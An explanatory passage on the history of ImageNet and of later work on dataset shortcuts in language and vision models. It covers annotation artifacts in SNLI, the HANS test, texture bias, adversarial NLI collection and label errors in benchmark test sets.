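By 2009, ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 synsets, including 147 categories of dog. About a fifth of the synsets had very few images. Some, like "vespertilian bat", were rare on the web, and others, like "two-year-old horse", are hard to show in a picture. To test accuracy, a separate group of people checked images from 80 synsets and found that 99.7% were correct. This check measured only whether the labelled object was in the picture, not whether other labels also fitted. Later audits found more to correct.

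### The yearly challenge

Researchers took little notice of the dataset at first, and some asked why anyone would collect thousands of categories when programs could not yet recognise one object well. In 2010 Li's group began a yearly competition, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The competition used 1,000 of the synsets, chosen so that none contained another, with about 1.2 million training images. Teams submitted their programs' answers for at least 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld.

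The categories were often much more specific than the basic level at which people ordinarily name things. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, to test finer distinctions. The older PASCAL challenge, on which they had modelled theirs, had a single category for all dogs.

Every image had one label, although many showed several objects. Nothing in a picture of a strawberry and an apple shows which of the two is the label. The organisers therefore let each program give five answers per image and counted the image as correct if any of them matched the label. Top-5 error is the share of images with no match. Five random guesses would give an error of 99.5%, the score of one entry in 2014. Top-1 error is stricter because it counts only the program's most probable label.

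The organisers also tried a measure closer to people's sense of similarity. It used WordNet's hierarchy to penalise mistaking a dog for a container ship more heavily than mistaking it for another breed. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error, which gave no credit for making sensible mistakes.

| Year | Winner | Approach | Top-5 error |
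|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Deeper convolutional network | 6.7% |

These figures are for entries that used only the training images provided. In 2012 the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The Toronto team's lead of almost ten points was far too large to be luck. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0% to 16.8% for Toronto's error and 25.7% to 26.7% for Tokyo's. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used convolutional networks, and by 2014 all the top ones did. Microsoft's ResNet won in 2015 with an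 error of 3.6%, and the last challenge took place in 2017.

Other parts of the competition required locating the objects. Workers marked an object by drawing the smallest rectangle that contained all its visible parts. Drawing takes much longer than checking, so a second worker checked the rectangle and a third looked for objects that still lacked one. In a test on ten categories, 99.2% of the rectangles fitted closely.

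From 2013 one task required programs to find every object from 200 categories, so the organisers needed to know whether each category was present in each image. Asking about all 200 separately for 60,000 images would have taken 12 million questions. Instead, workers first answered general questions, such as whether there was an animal in the picture. If the answer was no, the organisers could fill in "no" for cats, dogs and every other animal. The organisers mostly chose basic-level categories and merged bird species into "bird", because people find such categories easier to label.

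### The network that won in 2012

The Toronto entry, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, was a convolutional neural network with 60 million weights in eight layers. Its first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels. The network moved each filter across the photograph and computed how strongly each patch matched the filter. Later layers did the same to the results of earlier ones, so they could respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer gave a probability for each of the 1,000 labels.

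Training determined all of these weights, including those of the filters. Many of the 96 filters in the first layer came to respond to edges in particular directions, and others to blobs of colour. The network had learned from labelled pictures the kind of edge detector that programmers had been writing by hand for years.

The designers did build some knowledge into the network. Applying the same filter across the whole picture assumes that a pattern means much the same in the corner as in the middle, and it reduces the number of weights the network has to learn. Krizhevsky and colleagues argue that even ImageNet is too small to specify the task of object recognition without assumptions like these. A choice among 1,000 labels carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits, so the 1.2 million labels supplied at most about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights.

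The network could easily have memorised its examples, so the team used two main methods to prevent this. They trained it on smaller squares cut at random from each photograph and on their mirror images, which gave up to 2,048 versions of every photograph. They also switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers each time the network processed an image, so that no unit could depend on particular others. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, which are chips made for video games and can do many simple calculations at once.

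The labels did not indicate which categories resemble each other, but the network learned some of these resemblances anyway. For a photograph of a leopard, the other labels it ranked as likely were all kinds of cat. Krizhevsky and colleagues also compared images using the 4,096 numbers that the network computed just before its final answer. For a dog or an elephant, the training images with the most similar numbers showed other dogs or elephants in various poses, although the pictures were generally not alike pixel by pixel. These results come from five examples that the team chose to print, so they suggest a likeness to human judgements but do not measure it.

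### Comparing the winners with people

When GoogLeNet's error fell to 6.7% in 2014, it raised the question of how well people would do. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2014) explains why people don't reach 100% accuracy, even though people had checked the labels. The workers who checked them answered questions such as "Is this a Border Terrier or not?" about pictures that a search engine had found under that name. A person competing against the model sees an unlabelled picture of a dog and must choose among 120 breeds and 880 other categories.

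Andrej Karpathy, who worked in Li's laboratory at Stanford, built a web page that showed a test image beside the 1,000 categories, with 13 sample pictures of each. The person taking the test picked five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, most often because they did not know that the right category was on the list. The comparison therefore relied on two annotators who had practised. Karpathy practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 at about a minute per image, or 25 hours in total. His top-5 error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The second annotator practised on 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%.

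The 5.1% that many people later cited as "human error" on ImageNet is one researcher's score. It is weak evidence of how well people in general would do, and the second annotator's result shows how much practice mattered. Two trained people could also do better together. On the 204 images that both annotators labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet's error was 4.9%.

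Karpathy and GoogLeNet mostly failed on different images. He got about 76 wrong and the network about 102, but only 30 images were missed by both. In more than a third of his errors he confused similar kinds, usually of animals, and in another quarter he had overlooked a category. He had no trouble with small or thin objects, which accounted for about a fifth of the network's errors. One example was a quill in a person's hand, which a human viewer can recognise from the few feathers visible. The network also had difficulty with photographs altered with colour filters, and with drawings, statues and plush toys. None of Karpathy's errors in this sample occurred because an object was drawn or sculpted instead of real.

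In February 2015 Microsoft announced that it had passed the human score. Eckel (2015), in *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, reported that its network had a top-5 error of 4.94%, compared with Karpathy's 5.1%. The difference is about two images in 1,500. A score based on that many images is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, so the two were effectively level. Later winners got down to about 3%, which was clearly better than Karpathy's score.

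"Superhuman" was accurate in the sense that, for web photographs like those in ImageNet, the models' five guesses included the listed label more often than a practised person's did. Much of the advantage came from distinctions most people have never learned, such as those between breeds of dog. It did not mean that the models recognised dogs better than people do, and the errors with toys and statues suggested that GoogLeNet, at least, recognised some familiar things less well than people do.

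Programs also did not always get the right label from the object itself. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result that any entry from 2012 to 2014 had achieved for each category. For very large things, such as mosques and steel arch bridges, these results averaged 96.4% for naming, higher than for small objects. When the programs also had to mark where the thing was, the average fell to 73.4%, the lowest for any size. They attributed this to the distinctive backgrounds that very large things usually appear against, which help a program name the picture without finding the object in it.

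### How much of the progress came from data

Krizhevsky and colleagues write that ImageNet was "the essential missing ingredient" in the success of neural networks. Li and Deng make a similar case in their talk, but the competition's results support only part of this argument.

The labels alone were not enough to bring error rates down sharply. ImageNet's 1.2 million training images were available to everyone in 2010 and 2011, and the winners still had top-5 errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained their network on the 2010 images, and it had an error of 17.0% on that year's test, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best hand-designed system published in the meantime. All three learned from the same labels, so the difference must come from the method and the computing power behind it. The training images also stayed the same from 2012 to 2014,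 while the winning error fell from 16.4% to 6.7%.

Extra labels reduced the error on the 2012 challenge. A single Toronto network had an error of 18.2% when trained only on the challenge images, and 16.6% when trained first on all 15 million images that ImageNet had by autumn 2011. Twelve times as many images therefore reduced the error by 1.6 points, and even that may overstate their effect, because the second network also had an extra layer. Averaging five networks trained only on the challenge images reduced the error by 1.8 points, to 16.4%, with five times the computing but no new labels. Combining the two methods gave the 15.3% often quoted as the winning result for 2012. The runner-up, with 26.2%, used only the challenge images, so 16.4% is the fairer comparison.

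Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate the effect of more data from that of better methods on the task of finding every object in an image. Programs are scored out of 100, with higher scores for finding more of the objects with fewer false alarms, and the winning score rose from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014. Between those years, the organisers enlarged the training set from about 346,000 marked objects to 479,000. When the University of Amsterdam's team retrained its 2013 program on the larger set, the score rose 3.7 points, from 22.6 to 26.3. Its new program for 2014 scored 32.0 on the same data, so the new method added another 5.7 points. Other comparisons also found that more data added between one and four points, and the organisers concluded that most of the year's gain came from better algorithms. But the number of marked objects had grown by only 38%, so these comparisons are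 a poor test of what a hundredfold increase would do.

Graphics processors had a separate effect, because their memory and the training time the Toronto team would tolerate limited the size of its network. A network spread over two processors had a top-5 error 1.2 points lower than one with half as many filters in most layers on a single processor. The effects of design and speed were also hard to separate. The team used units that output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs on unchanged. In a test on a smaller dataset, a network of these units reached the same accuracy six times as fast as one with traditional units. The team says it could not have experimented with networks this large without that speed.

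Nobody can assign fixed percentages of the progress to data, training methods and computing power, because the gain from each depended on how much there already was of the others. Researchers had known the basic training procedure since the 1980s, but a network with 60 million weights would have memorised a dataset like Caltech-101, and training it without graphics processors would have taken far too long. ImageNet was necessary for the 2012 result, but most of the improvement over the next few years came from better networks trained on the same labels.

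ImageNet was also useful beyond the competition, because labels bought for a fraction of a cent each could help with other tasks. Researchers found that they could take a network trained on ImageNet, replace its final layer and continue training it on a much smaller collection for another task. They call the first stage pre-training and the second fine-tuning. This works because the early filters for edges, textures and shapes are useful for most photographs, so fine-tuning only has to adjust them. In the object-finding task of 2014, adding ImageNet's ordinary labelled images to the training data raised the Amsterdam team's score from 32.0 to 35.4, even though those labels do not include the objects' locations.

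By 2017, according to Li and Deng, most researchers were still pre-training on the challenge's million or so images, although the full collection had 15 million. Relatively few had used WordNet's hierarchy. Li's group had built ImageNet around the relations between categories, but researchers mostly treated these as 1,000 separate names.

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), by Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues at Google, used a much larger internal collection of 300 million images. A program, rather than a crowd, had assigned the labels from web signals, and the team estimated that about a fifth were wrong. Li and Deng quote the main finding, that performance on vision tasks still increased "linearly with orders of magnitude of training data size". This means that each tenfold increase in images adds about the same amount. If going from 1 million to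 10 million images adds two points, the next two points require another 90 million images, and the two after that another 900 million.

The gain on ImageNet itself was modest. A network trained first on the 300 million images gave the right first answer 79.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the same design trained only on ImageNet. The experiment supported Li's belief that more data would keep helping, but it also showed that hand labelling could not supply that data. At ImageNet's rate of several votes per image, the next tenfold increase would have required billions of answers.

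### Captions in place of labels

The web already contained many pictures with text beside them. People had written these captions for their own readers, without pay, much as people writing web pages had recorded common sense without meaning to. In January 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

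CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length, and a score measures how similar two lists are. During training, the model receives a batch of 32,768 images with their captions and has to match them up. Suppose a batch had only three photographs, of a cow, a goat and a lorry, and the cow photograph scored 2 with its own caption, 1 with the goat's and 0 with the lorry's. The same rule that converts label scores into probabilities gives the cow's own caption a probability of e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.67. The loss is −log 0.67, or 0.41. Training raises the score of the right pair and lowers the scores of the wrong ones, both when matching images to captions and when matching captions to images.

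The method therefore uses the same loss function as ordinary supervised learning, but without a fixed set of labels. To sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the researchers wrote a short phrase for each, such as "a photo of a whippet", and chose the phrase whose list of numbers was most similar to the image's. CLIP classified 76.2% of the images correctly. Without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images, it matched ResNet-50, a standard version of Microsoft's 2015 network that had trained on all of them.

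The model still depended on hand labelling in some ways. The team had collected its images by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, including the names of WordNet's synsets. They also checked the model repeatedly against labelled datasets while developing it, and tried different phrasings because a category name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has separate categories for crane the machine and crane the bird. Averaging 80 phrasings for each category gave the best results.

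CLIP also doesn't settle how much of the progress came from data, because computation increased too. Its largest version of the newer design trained for 12 days on 256 graphics processors, or about 3,000 processor-days, compared with about 11 on much slower chips for the Toronto network. CLIP did change the source of the human judgement. A caption's author chose what to mention, such as a gate, a breed or the weather, whereas a worker on Mechanical Turk had only confirmed a name that somebody else proposed. Developers increasingly trained general-purpose vision models on captioned images, or on images with no text, and kept hand-labelled images for testing and specialised tasks.

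ImageNet remained in use mainly as a test. The best models had passed 90% top-1 accuracy by 2021, and because some labels are wrong or ambiguous, differences between scores above that level mean little. Researchers still used it to check new image models in 2025. *DINOv3*, by Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta, reports 88.4% accuracy for a network that had learned from 1.7 billion images without labels or captions. The researchers left the network's weights unchanged and used ImageNet's labels only to train a simple final layer. A poor score would still count against a new image model in 2026, but a good score no longer distinguishes the best models, and developers of general-purpose AI systems mostly compare them on other tests.

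## Models that matched the labels without learning the concept, 2015 to 2020

### Crowds write the examples

ImageNet's workers only confirmed names for existing photographs. Language researchers often needed examples that nobody had written yet, so they paid crowd workers to write them. The best-known case is inference between sentences, in which a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Anyone who understands both sentences can usually tell, which made the task an attractive test of understanding. But earlier hand-labelled collections had at most a few thousand training pairs, too few to train a neural network.

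For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues had about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers write the hypotheses. Each worker read a photograph's caption without seeing the photograph and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In the instructions' example, the caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the three new captions were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Each new caption came with its label, because the worker had written it to fit that label.

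Using captions also removed an ambiguity. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. If both sentences describe one photograph, readers can assume they mean the same boat.

The collection, called SNLI, has 570,152 pairs. For about 57,000 of them, four more workers chose a label without knowing the author's. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%. A classifier based mainly on words and word pairs was 78.2% accurate and a neural network 77.6%, while guessing would be right about a third of the time. All the models that Bowman and colleagues examined had trouble when two sentences shared words but differed in who did what to whom. Given a premise about a man "being bitten by a German shepherd dog", they all predicted that "A man bit a dog" follows.

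For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers write reading-comprehension questions. Workers read a Wikipedia paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers in the text. They earned $9 an hour, and the web page blocked copying so that they would use their own words. They produced 107,785 questions on 536 articles. The score measures how much an answer's words overlap with a worker's. The first program scored 51.0% and people scored 86.8%, but within months *NewsQA* (2016) cited a program that scored 77.8%. *NewsQA* also estimated the human score by another method and got 80.7%, so on that estimate programs had almost caught up.

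### Guessing the label from half the question

By 2018 the best programs labelled more than 86% of SNLI correctly. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) tested how much of this accuracy required the premise, which in SNLI is a photo caption. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Whether "A woman is not taking money" follows from a caption depends on the caption, so a program without it should do no better than always giving the most common label, which scores 34.3%, but the classifier scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a later collection that workers wrote in the same way from more varied texts, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

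The classifier had learned the workers' writing habits. A quick way to write a false caption is to deny something, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were signs of contradiction. So were "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. For a true caption, workers replaced a word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For a caption that might be true, they added a detail or a reason, which made these sentences longer and introduced words like "sad" and "because". Some habits probably came from the instructions, whose example of a true caption contained both "animals" and "outdoors". None of the five most predictive words for contradiction in SNLI appeared in more than 3.2% of the contradictions, so the classifier had to combine many small clues.

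Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set into easy pairs, which the classifier had labelled correctly without the premise, and hard pairs, which it had not. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on these clues, and the 20.7-point gap supports this. However, their classifier scores zero on the hard pairs by definition, so 72.7% suggests that the full models also made considerable use of the premise.

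Some writing habits are specific to individual workers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets that recorded who wrote each example. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google had pre-trained on a large body of text, to identify the author of a question. CommonsenseQA has 11,096 questions by 132 workers. For its five most prolific writers, BERT's scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 means no missed or false identifications.

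These habits matter when a model is tested on questions by new writers. OpenBookQA has about 5,500 science questions written by 84 workers. Geva and colleagues tested BERT on questions by five workers whose writing was absent from the training set, and repeated the test with different workers for a total of five groups. In every group, accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. The individual figures are rough because each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions.

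Geva and colleagues checked whether the most prolific writers' questions were simply harder by moving up to 30% of a writer's questions into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, which suggests that the model had mainly lacked practice with the writer's phrasing. The effect was marginal in MultiNLI, which has about 400,000 examples by 380 workers. In a small dataset, accuracy on a test set written by the same few people as the training set can therefore greatly overstate how well a model will do on examples by other writers.

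### Matching words instead of meanings

The clues in SNLI come from the hypothesis alone. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models also used a shortcut involving both sentences, answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. This gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the same answer, which is now wrong, when the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

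HANS is a test built from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs for each. In every pair, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, but it follows from the premise in only half of the pairs. The test covers three versions of the shortcut. The last two columns show how often BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, was right.

| Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Example where this fails | Pairs where it works | Pairs where it fails |
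|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

Random guessing would score 50% in each of those columns. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set but got none of the pairs with swapped subject and object right. Three older models scored between 1% and 11% wherever the shortcuts fail.

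HANS is difficult for people too. Three linguists averaged 97%, but crowd workers averaged only 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 of 200 who failed simple control questions. The remaining workers were about equally accurate whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%). Someone who merely matched words would, like BERT, have scored near 100% when it followed and near zero when it didn't, so the workers' mistakes must have had other causes.

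### Cat shapes in elephant skin

Many researchers thought that image networks recognised objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using pictures in which shape and texture disagree. They used a program to redraw one picture with the surface appearance of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and made 1,280 of these images from 16 everyday categories. They told human participants that there was no right or wrong answer, showed them each image for 0.3 seconds and asked them to choose a category. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

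Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% for the Toronto network that won in 2012, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The three later networks were more accurate on ImageNet than the Toronto one but matched the shape less often. For the cat in elephant skin, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 64%.

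A model can predict many of ImageNet's labels with little knowledge of shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ignored how they fit together. Its five best guesses included ImageNet's label for 70.0% of the photographs. They then redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On these pictures, the patch network scored 10.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them scored 79.0%. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, this ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. Both had the same design and labels, so ResNet-50 had already been capable of learning shapes.

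### Why training finds shortcuts

As with the cows on grass, a shortcut lowers the loss wherever it predicts the label, and a training set can contain very few examples where it fails. In 2,419 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, and 2,158 of these (89%) are labeled "entailment". In 133 of the other 261, only the premise contains a negation, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care", so a model can get them right with a second crude rule about negation. A model that got all of the remaining 128 pairs wrong would lose 0.03 percentage points of training accuracy.

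The slope of the loss also favours shortcuts. Once a shortcut has raised the probability of the correct label to 0.99 on most examples, the slope for that label (p − 1) is only −0.01. Those examples then hardly change the weights, even though they could also have taught the model the intended rule. Simple features that work for most examples therefore have an advantage over complicated ones that work for all. Texture is probably one of the simple features, since a small patch of fur can be enough to detect it, while recognising a shape requires combining distant parts of the picture.

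The design of the model matters too. One of the older models in McCoy and colleagues' study, which received each sentence's grammatical structure as input, did slightly better on some HANS pairs than two others trained on the same data. But BERT probably already had the grammatical information it needed. McCoy and colleagues cite a study in which it did well on grammar tests that require telling a subject from an object. They argue that BERT had not learned from MultiNLI how that information bears on inference.

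### Shortcuts that are real regularities

Some of these clues also reflect facts about the world. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, a dog really is an animal, and a label isn't wrong just because a clue predicts it. Deleting the easy pairs could therefore remove examples from which a model might learn what "animal" means. It could also create new clues. If every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the word would show that the label must be one of the other two.

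Texture is also real evidence of what an object is. Elephant skin is a clue that the animal is an elephant, and people recognised almost all of Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of texture alone. If prototype theory is right, people rely on imperfect clues too, so a model that relies on them does not in itself depart from human concepts.

The important difference is how far each regularity extends beyond the dataset. "Nobody" predicts contradiction because workers tend to use it when asked to write a false caption, and there is no reason to expect the same pattern in a newspaper. Wrinkled grey skin indicates an elephant almost anywhere. It misleads only when it outweighs better evidence, as it might with a plush or bronze elephant, and GoogLeNet did have trouble with toys and statues. Word overlap falls between the two. A sentence that repeats part of another is often true if the other is,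 but a reader who notices "if" or "by" knows to check.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to add examples on which the shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to MultiNLI, increasing the training set by about 8%, and BERT then scored nearly 100% on HANS. To see whether it had learned a general rule, they repeated the training without some of the sentence templates. BERT handled several of the missing templates well. But when they left out pairs in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis, as "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", its accuracy on these fell from 100% to 0%. The training set still contained passive premises that don't entail the hypothesis, and BERT had apparently learned another shortcut from them, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

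Making the data more varied worked better for texture, although it lowered accuracy at first. A ResNet-50 trained only on the painted pictures had a top-5 accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% after normal training. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a network on both kinds of picture and fine-tuned it on the ordinary ones. That network reached 93.3% and was also better at locating objects.

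There is no simple way to remove workers' habits from the sentences they write. *HypoNLI* (2020) notes that asking for more diverse wording, filtering the results and collecting in several rounds all take more time and money. Geva and colleagues recommend using different workers for the training and test sets, which can reveal when a model relies on the habits of individual workers, but not when it relies on habits that all workers share.

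Another approach, called product of experts, keeps the data and changes the training. Researchers first train a deliberately limited model, such as one that reads only the hypothesis. While training the main model, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each label and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the limited model gives the correct label 0.9 and the main model gives each of the three labels a third. The combined probability of the correct label is 0.9, so its slope is −0.1, instead of −0.67 for the main model alone. If the limited model gives the correct label only 0.05 and a wrong label 0.9, the slope is −0.95. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs that the limited model gets wrong. After training, researchers use the main model alone.

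This method works only for clues that somebody has identified, and even then the results can be unstable. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for clues automatically before applying the method. On the HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, random guessing would score 50%, and BERT scored 9.5% with ordinary training. With the clues *UNMASK* found, BERT averaged 54.3% across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

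### Paying workers to fool the model

Crowd workers had supplied the misleading clues, and some researchers thought crowd workers could also find them. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues gave workers a short passage and a label and asked for a hypothesis that a model would get wrong. Workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and kept trying until the model failed or they ran out of attempts. At least two people had to confirm the label before a pair could enter the test set, and workers earned a bonus for each success that others confirmed. One worker read that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, and wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which the model wrongly labeled "entailment".

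After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and started again. The share of hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.6% in the third. The three rounds produced about 169,000 examples. After training on all of them, along with SNLI, MultiNLI and another dataset, RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 92.6% on SNLI's test set but 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the test sets from the first, second and third rounds.

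Adversarial collection did not remove the workers' habits. On the last two rounds, where chance is 33%, a RoBERTa that saw only the hypotheses scored 46.3% and 42.8%, less than three points below one that also read the passage. The method also favors examples that exploit the weaknesses of one kind of model. On the second round's test, the version of RoBERTa that workers had tried to fool scored 19.3%, while a similarly trained BERT, generally the weaker model, scored 32.6%.

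The new adversarial examples did not fix every old problem. Training on them raised RoBERTa's score on SNLI's hard pairs only from 84.5% to 84.7%, though both scores were well above the earlier 72.7%. It raised the model's score on a test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but made almost no difference on tests of misleading negation and word overlap.

*Dynabench* (2021) turned this procedure into a public web platform where researchers could keep collecting examples against the latest models. *Dynatask* (2022) describes projects on the platform about question answering and judging whether a text is positive or negative. In one project, a team at Stanford gave workers prompts to encourage natural and varied sentences.

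Contrast sets rely on experts instead. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a group of examples very close to an existing test example, each with its own correct label. A model passes only if it gets every example in the set right. For instance, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". A model that matches words gets one of the two right, so it has an accuracy of 50% yet passes no such sets. Contrast sets test category boundaries much more closely than a random sample does, but only in the places experts choose to test.

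### The same tests on later models

Larger language models no longer fail at inference in the way BERT did. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models, giving them a few worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning them. The largest scored at most 70% on the third round of Adversarial NLI and substantially higher on the other tests, including HANS. Following the word-matching rule on HANS means always answering "entailment", which scores 50%, so these models cannot have followed it throughout. A smaller model that the team trained from scratch on two trillion word pieces was still no better than chance on HANS, so size mattered. These 2024 scores probably understate what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

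Word overlap still affects performance on some tasks. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that large language models tended to do worse on inferences from metaphors when the two sentences shared fewer words, and suggested that overlap may explain much of their apparent success. New datasets also still contain such clues. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule that chooses among three labels from word overlap alone scored 57% before the data was filtered. After filtering, it scored 54% on the normal version and 40% on the hard version. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier can still guess labels without the premise when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences also worked well on another's,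 so different models' sentences seem to share patterns, much as the workers' sentences did.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) repeated the conflict test with small images. Networks trained in the standard way still classified mostly by texture, while networks that had also learned from language relied markedly more on shape. The study trained its own networks, so its results are only indirect evidence about commercial chatbots that accept pictures.

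Researchers have also found problems with the test. The shape score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so a network that names the shape in 20 of 100 images, the texture in 5 and something else in 75 scores 80%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the misleading texture from the background and left it only on the object. This raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on painted pictures had, without any change to the networks. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that some of the supposed textures contain recognisable outlines, so an answer counted as texture may depend on shape. The score is therefore a rough measure of how a network uses shape, but people saw the same flawed images and still chose the shape about 96%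 of the time.

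## Wrong labels, disagreement and disputed categories, 2019 to 2026

When a model's answer differs from the label, researchers normally count it as the model's mistake, but sometimes the label is at fault. The person who gave it may have slipped, the question may have been a poor way to find out what they saw, or people may disagree. From 2019 onwards, several groups re-examined the standard datasets to see how often this happens. Most studied ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 photographs with public labels. Researchers generally use it for testing because the organisers of the ImageNet challenge withheld the labels of the official test set.

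### Labels that are simply wrong

Having people recheck every label in a large dataset would cost about as much as labelling it again. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used models to choose which labels to check in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. A model that has not trained on an example gives it a probability for every label. The researchers used these probabilities to estimate how often examples of one category carry the label of another, and so how many labels are wrong in total. Each example's margin is the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other label. A photograph labelled "tiger" that gets 0.05 for tiger and 0.90 for cheetah has a margin of −0.85. If the estimate is 5,000 wrong labels, the method flags the 5,000 examples with the lowest margins.

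Five Mechanical Turk workers then compared each flagged example with sample pictures of both categories and said whether it matched the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the given label as an error if fewer than three of the five chose it. In ImageNet, the model flagged 5,440 labels and the workers confirmed 2,916 as errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. The error rate was 0.15% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 2.9% for a set of film reviews and an estimated 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of about 50 million sketches. The average over the ten datasets was 3.3%.

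The ImageNet figure combines different problems. For 1,428 images, most workers preferred the model's suggestion, so the label was plainly wrong. For 597 they chose both labels, for 293 they chose neither, and for 598 there was no majority. The figure also leaves out errors that the model did not flag. Experts, who spent 67 seconds per image compared with the workers' 5, found a problem with 16% of a sample of unflagged images, and Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true error rate was closer to 20%. But in more than half of the problems the experts found, both labels applied, so the original label was incomplete rather than false. A different label was clearly right for only 3.2% of the sample.

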